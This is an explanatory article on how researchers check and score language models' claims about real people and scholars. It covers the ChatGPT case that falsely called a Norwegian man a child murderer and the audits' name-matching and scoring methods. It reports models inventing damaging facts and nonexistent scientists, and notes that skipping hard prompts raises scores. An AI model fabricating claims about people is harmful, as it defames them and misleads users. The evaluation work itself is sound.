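# Hallucinated facts about real people and their publications: how language models' claims are checked and scored

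## Claims about a real person and the records they are checked against

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, readily answer questions about who someone is, which scientists work on a subject and what those scientists have published. Some answers contain false statements about real people, and some name people who do not exist. Researchers estimate how often this happens by comparing a model's statements with a record they treat as correct, often a database of scientific publications. Their results depend on the model, the record they chose, what they accept as a match and how they count a refusal to answer.

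Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held a public role, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. ChatGPT answered that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering them and attempting to murder a third son. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, reproduced the answer in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority.

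None of these crimes happened, and nobody has ever accused Holmen of any other. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and noyb described the age gap between them as eerily close to the one in the story. By the time of noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the public statement accompanying the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about a person and no longer produced the murder story. In a retest for Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, the chatbot listed people called Arve Holmen with business interests in Norway and added that they might or might not be the same person.

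In the complaint, dated 20 March 2025, noyb alleged a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. noyb also argued that the case belonged in Norway because OpenAI's Dublin office made no real decisions about the model, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. noyb's case log still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026. The last entry in the log is an update from the Irish commission dated 30 June 2025.

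### Hallucination and faithfulness

The usual word for what ChatGPT produced is hallucination. Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), apply the word to any case in which an AI system "generates new, factually incorrect information", and they exclude errors that the system reproduces from its training data. An evaluator who sees only the output can rarely tell whether an error is new or reproduced. A wrong year of birth looks the same whether it came from a web page with a typing error or had no source. Evaluations of claims about people therefore tend to use a looser definition, which counts any statement that a model presents as fact and that fails a factual check, whatever its origin.

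A claim can be tested for truth about the world or for faithfulness, which means agreement with a text that the user supplied, and the two tests can give different results. Suppose someone gives a model a CV from 2019 and asks for a short biography. The CV places its owner in Graz, but she moved to Vienna in 2022. A biography that places her in Graz would be faithful to the CV but false. If it placed her in Vienna instead, it would be true but unfaithful, because nothing in the CV supports that. Holmen supplied no text, so the claims in his case could be tested only for truth.

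Faithfulness is easier to score than truth about the world, because the evaluator has the text. To score truth about the world, the evaluator needs a reference record, which is the database or text treated as true when checking a claim. Holmen could check ChatGPT's answer from memory, but evaluators cannot ask every person concerned or look everyone up by hand. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 928,800 queries to 43 models, and two thirds of those queries asked for five or ten scholars at once. At that scale a program has to do the checking, and it needs a record it can search.

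### What the records contain

That audit is the third in a series titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*, and the records changed between audits. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked models to name physicists and looked for them in the publication data of the American Physical Society (APS), which go back to 1893. They took each person's total publications and citations from OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works and their authors. In the second, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) kept the APS data and also used OpenAlex to recognise variants of an author's name. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues looked beyond physics and used records from Semantic Scholar, an academic search index. Their dataset covers 6,686,108 scholars in six disciplines, from about 2 million in biology down to 359,000 in sociology. The figure for sociology may be low because the discipline is smaller, or because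 sociologists publish more of their work in books, which such indexes cover less well.

A publication database lists people only as authors. It doesn't record their children or criminal convictions, so it would have been useless for checking the story about Holmen. Evaluators who ask about politicians, actors or athletes usually turn to Wikipedia or its sister project Wikidata, which stores facts as separate entries (date of birth, employer, award received) that a program can query. Volunteers decide who is notable enough to include in either, so a private citizen will normally be missing from both.

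The open web covers far more people but is less reliable. Pages change or vanish, so two evaluations a month apart may check the same claim against different evidence. Coverage is also uneven. Espín-Noboa and Méndez point out that scholars who are senior or work in developed countries tend to be more visible online. A page can also mention a claim without supporting it. News stories such as the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* now mention both Holmen and the killing of two boys. A crude check that counted pages containing both would treat these stories as support for the claim, even though they all report it as false.

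### One sentence, five claims

ChatGPT's answer about Holmen mixed true and false details, so a single verdict on the whole would have been misleading. A single sentence can also mix them. For example, this sentence about a made-up physicist makes at least five claims: "Tomasine Veldrup is an early-career condensed-matter physicist who was active from 2001 to 2009 and wrote *Phonon Drag in Layered Oxides*." A checker has to look up each claim in a different part of the record. Evaluations of whole biographies automate this kind of division into claims.

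| Claim | What the checker looks up | What would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: there is a physicist of this name | The name, among the record's authors | Almost nothing, since databases do not list people who do not exist |
| Field: she works on condensed matter | The subject classification of her papers | A full list of her papers, all in another field |
| Years of activity: 2001 to 2009 | The dates of her papers | A full list of her papers, all from other years |
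| Career stage: she is early-career | The date of her first paper, and perhaps her last | A career age above the limit for "early" |
| Authorship: she wrote this paper | The paper, then its list of authors | The paper exists and other people wrote it |

Unlike the other details, career stage isn't stored in any database, so the checker has to compute a career age, the length of a scientist's publishing career. Two evaluators could agree on every date in the record and still disagree about the claim, because there is more than one way to count. If Veldrup's first paper appeared in 2001 and her last in 2009, her career lasted eight years, which sounds early. Counting from 2001 to 2025, as Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues would, gives 24 years, and they treat anyone with 20 years or more as senior.

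The
 check that a person exists also has to come before the checks on their attributes. In an example from Barolo and colleagues, a model asked for four early-career physicists names Albert Einstein, John Bardeen, Richard Feynman and Sheldon Cooper. The first three pass the existence check but fail on career stage. Cooper is a character in a television comedy, so he has no first publication from which to measure career stage. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore compute their scores for field, seniority and location only over the names they found in the record. These conditional scores need to be read together with the share of names that passed, because a model that names three real biologists and seven invented ones would get full marks for field.

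Passing the existence check is weak evidence on its own. In *Remembering Unequally* (2025), a study of co-author lists that draws on Google Scholar profiles, the model DeepSeek R1 answered one request for a researcher's co-authors with thirteen names that it labelled as hypothetical examples, including Li Chen, Rajesh Kumar and Ahmed Hassan. Any large database of scholars almost certainly contains people with those names, so they would pass an existence check even though the model had made up their connection with the researcher. Name matching has to deal with the separate problem of whether a matching name belongs to the right person.

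### Supported, contradicted, not found

A check can end in three ways. The claim is supported if the record contains something that agrees with it, and contradicted if the record contains something incompatible with it, such as an author list that omits Veldrup. If the record contains nothing that bears on the claim, the verdict is "not found", and the claim may still be true or false.

A claim that a person exists can almost never receive the middle verdict, because a publication database can show that a physicist exists but not that one doesn't. Every invented name therefore ends up as "not found", along with every real person missing from the database (the coverage gap). The audits' main score divides the number of names that match an author in the record by the number of different names in the answer, so a real person missing from the database lowers the score exactly as much as an invented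 one. Barolo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the names they counted as hallucinated may belong to real authors outside the APS data, while others appear to be entirely fictitious.

Suppose a model names 100 physicists, of whom 90 are real and 10 are invented, and the record contains 80% of the real ones. Ignoring chance matches, the checker finds 72 names and reports 72% accuracy, when the true figure is 90%. Of the 28 names it doesn't find, 18 belong to real people. In general, measured accuracy is true accuracy multiplied by the share of the model's real names that the record contains. Comparing two models is therefore reliable only if the record covers their real names about equally well, which is doubtful when one mostly names famous physicists and the other obscure ones.

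Not finding evidence for a claim in a record counts against the claim only to the extent that the record would contain that evidence if the claim were true. Barolo and colleagues asked for scientists who had published in APS journals. If a named scientist is missing from the society's own publication data, that is strong evidence that they haven't published there, though the name may be recorded under a different spelling or variant, which is the main remaining doubt. But Barolo and colleagues also use publication in an APS journal to test whether someone is "a real scientist". Absence from the data is much weaker evidence against that broader claim, because a physicist can spend a whole career publishing elsewhere.

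The claims in the story about Holmen divide in the same way. Before the complaint, a web search would presumably have turned up neither his three sons nor the murder conviction ChatGPT attributed to him. The lack of results is no evidence against the sons, because most people's children leave no public trace. It is strong evidence against the conviction, because ChatGPT's answer described wide media coverage, and a double child murder that shocked a whole country would have left thousands of pages behind.

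### Precision, recall and abstention

After checking each claim, an evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. Suppose the evaluator picks ten scientists and asks a model to name each one's first published paper. The model names a paper for eight and answers "I don't know" for the other two. The record supports six of the eight answers, contradicts one, and does not contain the paper named in the last.

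Factual precision is the share of the model's claims that the record supports, here six out of eight, or 75%. Recall is the share of the requested facts that the model supplied correctly, here six out of ten, or 60%. An abstention is a refusal to answer or an "I don't know" reply, and the abstention rate here is two out of ten, or 20%. These figures count the paper missing from the record as an error. If an evaluator set it aside as undecidable, precision would be six out of seven, or about 86%.

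Scoring by precision alone rewards caution, because a model that answered only one of the ten questions, and got it right, would score 100% for precision and 10% for recall. If only recall is scored, the model does better by guessing, since a wrong answer counts the same as no answer. Recall also requires a complete list of correct answers, which doesn't exist for many requests. The ten scientists each have one first paper, but there is no agreed list of the physicists a model should name when a user asks for some experts. The audits' share of matched names is therefore a form of precision, computed over the names the model gave.

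Abstentions therefore need a separate count. Espín-Noboa and Méndez compute explicit refusals as a share of all attempts, including failed ones, and measure factual accuracy only on replies with a usable list of names. Their refusals include replies in which a model declines to filter scientists by ethnicity, which don't show what it could have answered. *Remembering Unequally* includes a clearer abstention. DeepSeek R1 responded to another request for co-authors by giving no names, explaining that it had no live access to academic databases, and recommending Google Scholar. The thirteen "hypothetical" co-authors are harder to classify. The label means the names aren't presented as real, but the user had asked for real ones, and a program that extracts names from replies would score all thirteen.

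## How the scholar audits ask for names and decide which answers to score

Lisette Espín-Noboa, who worked on all three *Whose Name Comes Up?* audits, thought language models might be able to name scientists whom Google Scholar leaves out. Espín-Noboa told Computer Weekly that the audits began with the questions that had to be answered first, namely how much information the models held about people and whether they were biased towards men.

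The three audits work in much the same way. A program sends a model a fixed request for names, repeats it many times, discards the replies it cannot use and looks up the remaining names in a database. Discarding replies affects the scores, because a model scores higher if its weakest answers are never looked up.

Barolo and colleagues tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They avoided commercial chatbots because those may search the web or change without notice. Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned the method into a reusable benchmark, LLMScholarBench, and ran it on 22 models, including two of Google's proprietary Gemini models. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues extended it beyond physics. The newest models in any of the audits date from 2025.

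| | Barolo and colleagues | Espín-Noboa and Méndez | Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 6 | 22 | 43 |
| Disciplines | Physics | Physics | Biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology, sociology |
| Different prompts | 18 | 18, plus variants | 2,160 |
| Runs of each prompt per model | 93 | 62 (fewer for Gemini) | 10 |

The 93 runs come from three queries a day for 31 days, from 9 December 2024 to 8 January 2025. Espín-Noboa and Méndez queried most of their models twice a day from 19 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. They had less credit for the Gemini models, which they ran for only ten days in October 2025.

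Repeating a prompt shows how stable a model's answers are, but it doesn't always add evidence about the model's factual knowledge. Mixtral, one of the six models in the first audit, gave the same names every time it answered a given prompt, so 93 replies provided no more evidence of its knowledge than one.

The physics audits also differ in temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Barolo and colleagues fixed it at zero. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven values for each model and kept the one with the highest factual accuracy among those that still gave mostly usable replies. They chose it using the same tasks they later scored, so their results show each model near its best, and someone using a default setting might get worse answers.

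### The tasks and the prompts

Both physics audits use five tasks. In the first audit, three of them require the model to add a supporting detail to every name.

| Task | Versions | Detail required with each name |
|---|---|---|
| Top experts | The 5 or the 100 most influential physicists | None |
| Field | Condensed matter and materials physics, or physics education research | The DOI (a publication's permanent code) of a paper they wrote in that field |
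| Decade | Active in 1950–1960 or 2000–2010 | Years of activity within the period |
| Career stage | Early-career or senior | Estimated career age |
| Statistical twins | Ten reference people | None |

Espín-Noboa and Méndez describe asking for the DOI and the years, but do not mention career age.

A statistical twin is a scientist whose record resembles someone else's, for example in publications and citations. The ten reference people form five pairs, each with one male and one female name. One pair is the well-known network scientists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, and another is two physicists picked at random. The other three pairs are controls: the politicians Emmanuel Macron and Kamala Harris, the television physicists Sheldon Cooper and Leslie Winkle, and two names from a random name generator. No physicist has a publication record like Macron's, so the sensible reply to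 a request for his statistical twin is to decline or ask what the request means.

Refusals were harder to interpret in the first audit because its prompt never explained "statistical twins". Output from Google's Gemma 2 included the objection that the term was subjective and undefined. Espín-Noboa and Méndez then added a short explanation about similar scholarly metrics and research focus, which makes it easier to interpret a refusal as a judgement on the request itself.

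The prompt changes little between tasks except for the criterion. The model must list leading physicists who have published in APS journals. To do this, it must find a full name, verify that the person qualifies, reason through the criteria, avoid duplicates and repeat. It must answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with the most relevant scientists first.

Some of the instructions in the first audit conflict. The prompt asks for a JSON array, which begins and ends with square brackets, but also says the output should begin and end with curly braces. It asks for an explanation after the list and tells the model not to limit the list's length, even when the task is to name five people. The instructions, rather than a lack of knowledge about physicists, may therefore explain why a model failed to produce a usable list. Espín-Noboa and Méndez dropped the line about braces and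 the request for a closing explanation.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote a different prompt to test whether the answers depend on who is asking. The model plays either a doctoral student looking for an advisor or a recruiter, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa. The prompt is in English, Spanish or German. It asks for one, five or ten junior or senior professors in one of six disciplines, each with two subfields, and does not use decades or twins. These options give 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 6 × 2 = 2,160 prompts.

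In that audit, the model must give each person's current affiliations and research areas, a reason for the choice, and a source, which is a web address or "N/A" if the model has none. The first audit's field prompt doesn't allow "N/A", so a model that can name a physicist but not supply a DOI has to break the format, leave the person out or make up a DOI.

The country in the prompt is also ambiguous. It is where the student or recruiter is, and the listed criteria do not require the professors to work there. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues still count a professor based elsewhere as a location mismatch, though a student in Ecuador might be happy with an advisor in Canada.

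### What the reference records cover

The APS data used in the physics audits contain 678,916 papers by 468,090 authors and end in 2020. The field task covers two fields of very different sizes. About 86,000 of these authors have published on condensed matter and materials, and about 1,000 on physics education.

The data also end in 2020, so they omit any physicist whose first APS paper appeared later, although both audits asked their questions after that. This affects the early-career task most. If "early-career" means having first published no more than ten years ago, then for a question asked in December 2025, the data cover people who started between late 2015 and 2020 but miss everyone who started in the following five years. A model would lose marks for correctly naming these newer physicists.

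Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues supplemented their Semantic Scholar records with publication counts, career spans and the country of each scholar's latest affiliation, all from OpenAlex.

### Which replies count

Before looking up any names, a program sorts the replies. Espín-Noboa and Méndez use seven labels:

- **Valid:** a complete list in the required format.
- **Verbose:** a complete list with extra text around it.
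- **Fixed:** a malformed list, part of which a program can recover.
- **Skipped:** a list that mixes proper names with unusable entries such as placeholders.
- **Refused:** an explicit statement that the model will not or cannot comply.
- **API error:** a request that failed for technical reasons, such as a timeout.
- **Invalid:** an empty reply or text that the program can't interpret.

Only replies labeled "valid" or "verbose" get a factuality score. Espín-Noboa and Méndez exclude lists that their program repaired, so that a model gets no credit for the repairs. Barolo and colleagues apply the same rule with fewer labels, and they label Gemma 2's refusals "invalid".

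Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues sort replies into valid, empty, fixed, refused and invalid, and score only the valid ones. These made up 86.18% of the total, so roughly 128,000 replies were not scored. To test the sorting, two people independently labelled 100 replies and agreed on 89. The sorting program matched their final labels on 87. That is respectable, but the 13% error rate is about as large as the share of replies discarded, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the right replies were scored.

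### Retries, refusals and validity

Both physics audits allow up to three attempts at each request and keep the first usable reply. Espín-Noboa and Méndez then compute two rates with different denominators. If N is the number of scheduled requests and M the number of attempts, M lies between N and 3N, and

Refusal rate = refused attempts ÷ M

Validity = requests that eventually produced a usable list ÷ N

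Suppose a program makes 62 requests with the same prompt. The model answers 40 on the first attempt, refuses 12 once before answering, and refuses the other 10 three times. There are 40 + 24 + 30 = 94 attempts, of which 42 are refusals. The refusal rate is 42/94, or 45%, while validity is 52/62, or 84%. The two rates can add up to more than 100% because a request that is refused and then answered counts in both.

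However, if every request ends in a usable list within three attempts, at least one attempt in three must have succeeded, so the refusal rate can't exceed 67%. Yet Espín-Noboa and Méndez report a validity of 100% and a refusal rate of 91% for Llama 3.3 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models, and those figures can't both follow from the formulas. One possible explanation is that the program detects refusals by searching for 39 terms, including "because", and so may flag replies that also contain a usable list. The published refusal rates are best treated as rough.

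Validity in the third audit is instead the share of all replies that were usable. A model that gives a usable list on 60% of its attempts would have a validity of 60%. With three independent attempts, its chance of giving at least one usable list would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

### Why refusing hard requests can raise the score

The factuality score is an average over usable replies, so an unanswered request doesn't lower it. Suppose two models each receive six easy requests and four hard ones, and each request asks for ten names.

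Model A answers every request. On the easy requests, 54 of its 60 names are real (90%), and on the hard ones, 20 of 40 are real (50%), so its overall score is 74%. Model B answers only the easy requests, and 48 of its 60 names are real, so its score is 80%. Model B is less accurate than Model A on the easy requests but scores higher overall, because the score leaves out the hard requests that Model B refused.

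Espín-Noboa and Méndez's figures for each prompt suggest how large the effect could be. On average, 88% of names pass the existence check on the eight prompts that don't involve twins, compared with 74% on the ten that do. A model that matched these averages would score 80% if it answered all 18 prompts and 88% if it skipped the ones about twins. Models do skip these prompts. About half of the requests for twins of politicians never produced a usable list, compared with 2% of the requests for five top experts.

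This complicates comparisons between models. DeepSeek V3.1 has the highest factuality in that audit, 93%, but produced a usable list for only 65% of requests. Llama 3.1 70B scored 84% and answered nearly every request. Counting unanswered requests as zero would reverse the order, with DeepSeek at about 60% and Llama at 84%, but it would also unfairly penalize a model for declining to find a physicist similar to Macron. It is better to compare two models only on prompts that both answered.

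The detailed tables from Barolo and colleagues allow such a comparison. The researchers describe Gemma 2 as the best model at naming physicists active in the requested decade. Its score of 70% comes entirely from the 1950s, because it refused to answer for the 2000s. Mixtral answered for both decades and averaged 46%. For the 1950s alone it scored 62%, which reduces Gemma 2's lead from 24 points to 8.

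Two small Llama models also have no result for the 2000s, but for reasons other than caution. One produced lists that needed repair, and the other ran into the hosting service's limit on requests.

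## Checking that a named scientist exists

Once a program has discarded the unusable replies, it looks up the remaining names in the reference record. The existence score, which the audits call author factuality, is the share of distinct names in a reply that match the record. Espín-Noboa and Méndez calculate it for each reply and then average over all replies. A name repeated within a reply counts once, which matters for models like Mixtral, whose list of physics education researchers was more than half repeats. Each reply has equal weight, so a list of five names counts as much as a list of 100. If all five names in one reply match and 60 of 100 match in another, the model scores 80%, although only 62% of its names are in the record.

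### How LLMScholarBench matches names

The same physicist may appear as Richard Feynman in a model's reply and as R. P. Feynman on a paper. A program that accepted only identical names would reject many real scientists, so LLMScholarBench looks for names that are similar enough:

1. It puts names into lower case, removes titles such as "Dr.", special characters and extra spaces, and replaces accented letters with plain ones.
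2. It splits the model's version at the spaces into first, middle and last names. For the authors in the APS data, it takes the usual name, the longest known version and any alternatives from OpenAlex.
3. It compares the full names and their parts using Jaro–Winkler similarity, a measure that runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).
4. A comparison of full names passes above 0.85, and a comparison of parts passes above 0.7.
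5. Each pair of names can have up to nine scores. If at least five pass, the program treats the names as a match.

Jaro–Winkler similarity depends on how many characters two names share, with a bonus if they begin alike. Suppose the names have a and b characters, including spaces. Let m be the number of characters in one name that have an identical partner in roughly the same place in the other, and t half the number of these that are out of order. Then

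Jaro similarity (J) = [m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m] ÷ 3

Jaro–Winkler similarity = J + 0.1 × p × (1 − J)

where p is the number of characters, up to four, that the names share at the start.

"Jon Smith" has nine characters and "John Smith" has ten. All nine characters of the shorter name match in order, so the Jaro similarity is J = (9/9 + 9/10 + 9/9) ÷ 3 = 0.967. Both names start with "Jo", which raises the similarity to 0.967 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.033, or about 0.973. The first names alone score 0.93 and the surnames are identical. So if the record contains a John Smith but no Jon Smith, a model that names Jon will very probably get credit for naming a real physicist. That credit is correct only if the model misspelled John's name, rather than inventing Jon or referring to someone else. The program can't distinguish these cases because it has only the names.

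The threshold for parts of names is especially lenient. It accepts Muller for Mueller (0.92), two ways of writing Müller, and Bill for William (0.73), which helps real people pass. It also accepts Joan for John (0.87) and Wang for Huang (0.78). Five comparisons have to pass for a match, so one lenient comparison isn't enough. But Joan Smith and John Smith also score 0.947 as full names and would probably count as the same person.

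### A stricter lookup

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues changed the procedure for their audit of six disciplines. They prompt the model for first names and surnames separately, so the program doesn't have to guess where the surname starts. The program then searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex independently.

In Semantic Scholar, the program considers only scholars whose surnames begin with the same two letters as in the model's version, because comparing every name with 6.7 million others would take too long. The full names must again have a similarity above 0.85, and every part of the model's version longer than one letter must also match a part of the scholar's name with a similarity of at least 0.95. None of the pairs of first names or surnames above would pass. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues added this rule because several half-similar parts can give the whole name a high score even if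 no single part matches well.

In OpenAlex, the program accepts only identical names, after removing accents and capitals. If several people have the name, it picks the most cited.

The stricter rule can miss a real scientist because of a spelling difference. The program turns Müller into Muller, so a scientist whom Semantic Scholar lists as Mueller will fail the check there unless a Muller with the same first name exists. OpenAlex may still provide a match, but the appendix does not specify whether a match in one database is enough when the other has none.

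Two people checked 38 of the recommended scholars by hand. The program's precision and recall were both 95.2%. With 38 names, that means it found 20 of the 21 scholars who existed according to the annotators, and wrongly accepted one of the 17 who didn't. This is encouraging, but with only 17 such names, the true rate at which invented names pass could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 27%. The check may also miss the most important kind of error, which is accepting an invented scholar who shares a name with a real one. If the annotators accepted any scientist with the right name, they would have made the same mistake as the program.

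### Invented names that pass and real scientists who fail

When a name matches several authors in the APS data, LLMScholarBench counts it as correct because at least one scientist with that name exists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez chose this rule to avoid rejecting real scientists, and they leave it to future work to identify which one the model meant. An invented name therefore also counts as correct if anyone in the data happens to have it.

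Some names are shared by more scientists than others. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, wrote a program to tell apart Chinese authors with the same name and ran it on 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The papers had 81,177 different author names in Chinese characters, but only 68,601 in Pinyin, the spelling in Latin letters that international databases use. The program assigned the Pinyin names to 99,222 people, or about 145 people for every 100 names. The real number of people may be somewhat lower, because in tests on 80 pairs of names the program rarely treated two people as one but sometimes failed to recognise that two papers had the same author.

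Chinese people often share a romanized name because the 100 most common family names cover about 87% of the population, full names usually have no middle name or initial, and many characters share a Pinyin spelling. At least three names written with different Chinese characters become "Wang Wei" in Pinyin. A model that invents a physicist called Wang Wei is therefore much more likely to get credit for naming a real person than one that invents Tomasine Veldrup.

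Real scientists can also fail the check because the data don't cover their publications. The first audit requires an APS publication, which is a particular problem in physics education, where researchers also publish in non-APS journals such as the *American Journal of Physics*. The six-discipline audit uses Semantic Scholar data that stop in 2019, so a scholar who first published after that can pass only through an exact match in the audit's March 2026 copy of OpenAlex.

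A larger database leaves out fewer real scientists, but it also contains more names that an invented scientist could match. The Semantic Scholar data have about 14 times as many people as the APS data. They also cover six disciplines, and the program checks that a name exists before it looks at the person's field, so an invented sociologist can pass the first check because a biologist has the same name.

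Suppose a model names 100 scientists, 60 real and 40 invented. A small record contains 70% of the real ones, and 5% of the invented names match somebody by chance. The checker finds 42 real scientists and 2 invented ones, for a score of 44%. A larger record contains 95% of the real scientists, but 30% of the invented names match somebody. The checker finds 57 real scientists and 12 invented ones, for a score of 69%. The true figure is 60%, so the small record gives the model too low a score and the larger one gives it too high a score.

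More generally, if r is the share of a model's names that are real, c the share of real names that the record contains, and h the share of invented names that match by chance, then

Measured score = r × c + (1 − r) × h

This ignores real scientists who are missing from the record but have a namesake in it. If c and h are the same for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by c − h. In the example, c − h is 65% for both records, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as 13 points with either one. The larger record would raise both models' scores without making the models easier to tell apart. A larger record makes that easier only if it increases coverage by more than it increases chance matches.

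### Profiles that mix several people

Databases such as OpenAlex also use an algorithm to work out which papers belong to the same person, because papers usually list their authors' names but often lack unique identifiers for them. This process, called author disambiguation, can wrongly merge several people into one profile or split one person across several.

A merger is harder to spot. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes an OpenAlex profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, equal to one a day for 52 years. It also mixes names and institutions. According to *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, profiles commonly list dozens of institutions, many of which have no connection to the author.

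A database can also split one person's record across several profiles. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found that OpenAlex had divided one researcher, Lijun Sun, among five profiles. A search for similar cases produced 164 candidates, of which 150 remain unresolved. With looser criteria, the study could not distinguish one person with two profiles from two people with the same name at the same institution.

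Estimates of how common these errors are differ widely. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex and a competing index, Dimensions, with 30 institutions' records of their own researchers' work. The institutions' records confirmed only 50.4% of the publications that OpenAlex attributed to these researchers, against 69.6% for Dimensions. Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions, and some unconfirmed publications may be correctly attributed but missing from the institutions' records. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, in a hand check of 100 randomly chosen OpenAlex authors, 96% had profiles containing only their own papers.

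One result is a share of publications and the other a share of people, so they conflict less than they seem to. If there were 99 accurate profiles with 50 papers each and one like Xiaohong Chen's, 99% of the profiles would be accurate, but the remaining one would contain 79% of the papers.

Google Scholar, the source of the profiles in *Remembering Unequally*, has similar problems. *Google Scholar’s citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (Times Higher Education, 2025) describes a British education professor who ranked highly in educational leadership mainly because of papers on nuclear physics. Scholars can correct their own profiles, but many don't, and some benefit from the mistakes.

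Most of these errors do little harm to the existence check alone, which Lijun Sun would pass with five profiles or one. But LLMScholarBench also accepts the alternative names in OpenAlex, and a merged profile can include several people's names, which gives an invented name more chances to match. When the six-discipline audit finds several people with the same name, it picks the most cited, which tends to favor merged profiles because they combine several people's citations. The field, dates and country it checks next may then partly belong to someone else.

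Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suspect that merged identities affected one of their results. Prompts set in Japan produced the scholars with the most publications and citations of any country they tested. The researchers suggest that databases are especially prone to merging the records of different people with Asian names written in Latin letters, which could make some of these scholars look more prominent than they are.

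### Existence rates by task

In the first audit, most models scored above 80% for existence when asked for top experts, for physicists in a given field or for physicists active in a given decade. They scored lower on requests involving career stage or statistical twins. Scores also varied widely between requests of the same kind, which the averages don't show. The table gives the average share of names that Barolo and colleagues found in the APS data. A dash means that a model produced no replies they could score.

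| Model | Condensed matter | Physics education | 1950s | 2000s | Early-career | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90% | 70% | 100% | – | 78% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 84% | 100% | – | 40% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | 60% | 90% | – | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95% | 32% | 90% | 70% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92% | 90% | 92% | 90% | 10% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 72% | 95% | 93% | 77% | 87% |

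Mixtral scores 95% for condensed matter but 32% for physics education, and Llama 3 70B scores 92% for senior physicists but 10% for early-career ones. Each Mixtral figure comes from a single list, because the model repeated the same list every time.

Gaps in the APS data probably explain some of this, since the data leave out the newest physicists and include only some of the research on physics education. But Llama 3 70B scored 90% for physics education against the same data, and two other Llama models scored 77% and 78% for early-career physicists, so models could answer both requests with names in the data. Mixtral and Llama 3 70B either invented more names or named real people who are missing from the data, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

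Even the 10% for Llama 3 70B may be too high. The early-career names that did match all had the same career length, 39 years, and the same publication rank, above 99.6% of APS authors, which suggests that they were all the same person. Either the model listed a veteran as an early-career physicist, or it invented a name that a veteran happens to have.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez found a similar pattern in newer models. Apart from requests for twins, requests for early-career physicists had the lowest existence scores, while those for the top five experts and for physicists from the 1950s had some of the highest. In a separate experiment, they asked for 100 top experts with various restrictions. Scores were lowest when they asked only for women, only for Black scientists or only for rarely cited ones. Women and Black scientists are minorities in the APS data. Rarely cited scientists are common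 there, but models may have learned few of their names. In each case, a model asked for 100 people may run out of names it has learned and invent others. It may also name real scientists who are missing from the APS data.

### Twins of people who are not physicists

Barolo and colleagues report that the control prompts, which ask for twins of politicians and fictional people, increased the number of names missing from the APS data. They describe the number of missing names as low overall and don't give rates for individual prompts. Gemma 2 produced no usable list of twins for anyone, real or fictional. The other five models produced lists for at least some of the fictional people.

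Llama 3 8B produced usable lists of twins for Leslie Winkle, one of the television physicists, but there are no publication statistics for those twins, presumably because none of the names matched anyone in the record. The same is true of Mixtral's twins for Albert-László Barabási, who is real and famous. So a model can list names that aren't in the record even when the reference person is real.

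The names that did match often belonged to prominent scientists. The matched twins of Winkle and Sheldon Cooper had, on average, more publications than about 79% of APS authors. The figures were 70% and 68% for the two randomly generated names, but only 52% for the randomly chosen female physicist, who is a real person. Barolo and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to default to well-published physicists whoever the reference person is.

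This habit raises the existence score. A model that named Richard Feynman as the statistical twin of Sheldon Cooper would score 100%, even though Cooper is a fictional character with no publication record to compare with Feynman's.

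## Checking field, years of activity and career stage

Once a name passes the existence check, the audits test it for an attribute match, meaning that the reference record agrees with what the prompt asked for. The audits give these tests similar labels but apply different rules, so the same person can pass in one audit and fail in another.

| Attribute | Barolo and colleagues | Espín-Noboa and Méndez | Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues |
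|---|---|---|---|
| Field | The model's DOI leads to a paper by this person in the field | At least one paper in the field | The person's primary field |
| Period | The person's publishing career covers the period | At least one paper in the period | Not tested |
| Career stage | Career age, measured in two ways | Years from first to last paper | Years from first paper to 2025 |
| Location | Not tested | Not tested | Country of affiliation on the most recent paper |

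### Field

Espín-Noboa and Méndez check whether the person has published in the APS category for the requested field. One paper is enough, so a particle physicist with 200 papers, one of them on superconductors, counts as an expert on condensed matter.

This rule is much easier to satisfy for a large field. An author picked at random from the APS data would pass 18% of the time for condensed matter and 0.2% for physics education. Models also tend to name prolific physicists, who have had more chances than most to write a paper on condensed matter.

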